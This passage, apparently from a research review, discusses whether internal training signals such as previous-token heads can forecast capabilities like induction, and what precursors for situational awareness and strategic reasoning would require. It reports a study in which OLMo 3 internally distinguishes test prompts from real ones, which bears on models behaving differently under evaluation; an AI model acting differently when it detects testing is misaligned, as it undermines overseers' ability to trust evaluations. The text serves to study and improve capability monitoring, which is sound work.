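| 0 to 900 | The model learned to predict from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common short phrases, and the future induction circuit began to connect |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The second-stage connections appeared before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, so they are an even earlier sign of induction than the previous-token head. But the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished model.

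Unlike a known precursor, the coefficient can show that something is changing but not what, and Hoogland and colleagues expect it to register only large changes. During live monitoring, a real plateau would also be hard to distinguish from a brief pause until more of the curve was available. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. They add that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers first study the finished mechanism and then look for it in saved checkpoints.

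### How far the induction result transfers

The order of events holds in larger public models. Howe checked seven training runs from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, and induction never came before the previous-token head. In OLMo 2, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens, and induction appeared by the next tested checkpoint, at 21 billion. But public collections rarely include many runs of one recipe with closely spaced checkpoints, so they can't show whether the previous-token head predicts when induction will appear in an individual run.

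Even a valid precursor can be hard to track, because the attention heads responsible for it can change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* finds that, in three models with about 1 billion active parameters, the heads that perform induction when it first appears overlap by only about a third with those that perform it in the final model. A signal measured on a fixed set of heads could therefore weaken while the capability remained. Searching all the heads at each checkpoint avoids this.

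The forecasts concern one narrow skill in very small models. Howe ran the experiments on a single gaming graphics card, which made dozens of positive and negative runs possible. A frontier model developer usually has one run of each recipe and no comparison run in which the capability can't form.

### What situational awareness and strategic reasoning would require

Neither ability has an established precursor. For situational awareness, the nearest candidate is an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones. Heidari and colleagues found it in OLMo 3 at the end of pretraining, before remarks about testing became more common. When they pushed the activations toward the "test" side during generation, three of the four final models they tried made more such remarks, which shows that the distinction can influence behavior.

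That is some evidence of a causal link, but not that the probe would make a useful alarm, because it barely predicts which responses will mention a test. The direction also changed during fine-tuning, so a monitor calibrated in pretraining would soon need recalibration. The study covers only four training stages, so it can't measure a lead time.

Researchers would also have to agree on what to forecast. Uuk and colleagues say the evidence on situational awareness is more contested than the evidence on any other property they reviewed. One of their concerns is that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU. A signal that predicted the dataset score might therefore be predicting only general ability.

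Once researchers agree on a test, they would need a candidate precursor and a reason to think the capability depends on it. For strategic reasoning, they could look for an internal representation of what another player believes, separate from what the model has been told. They would then have to show that disrupting this representation during training delays strategic reasoning, as others have done for one grammatical skill.

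Negative runs would be harder to build than for induction, but possible. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter models that failed to acquire dangerous biological knowledge because researchers had filtered it from the training data. A similar project could remove text about language models and AI testing. The project would also need trap cases like Howe's second language. A model trained to separate benchmark questions from user messages, but given no information about its own situation, might have the candidate precursor and still lack situational awareness. For strategic reasoning, the trap could be a model that has read many stories about mistaken beliefs but has never had to choose an action against an opponent.

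Until someone runs such tests, a team can treat a candidate signal as a reason to test more often. It shouldn't postpone its ordinary tests when the signal is absent, because the model might acquire the capability without showing the signal first.
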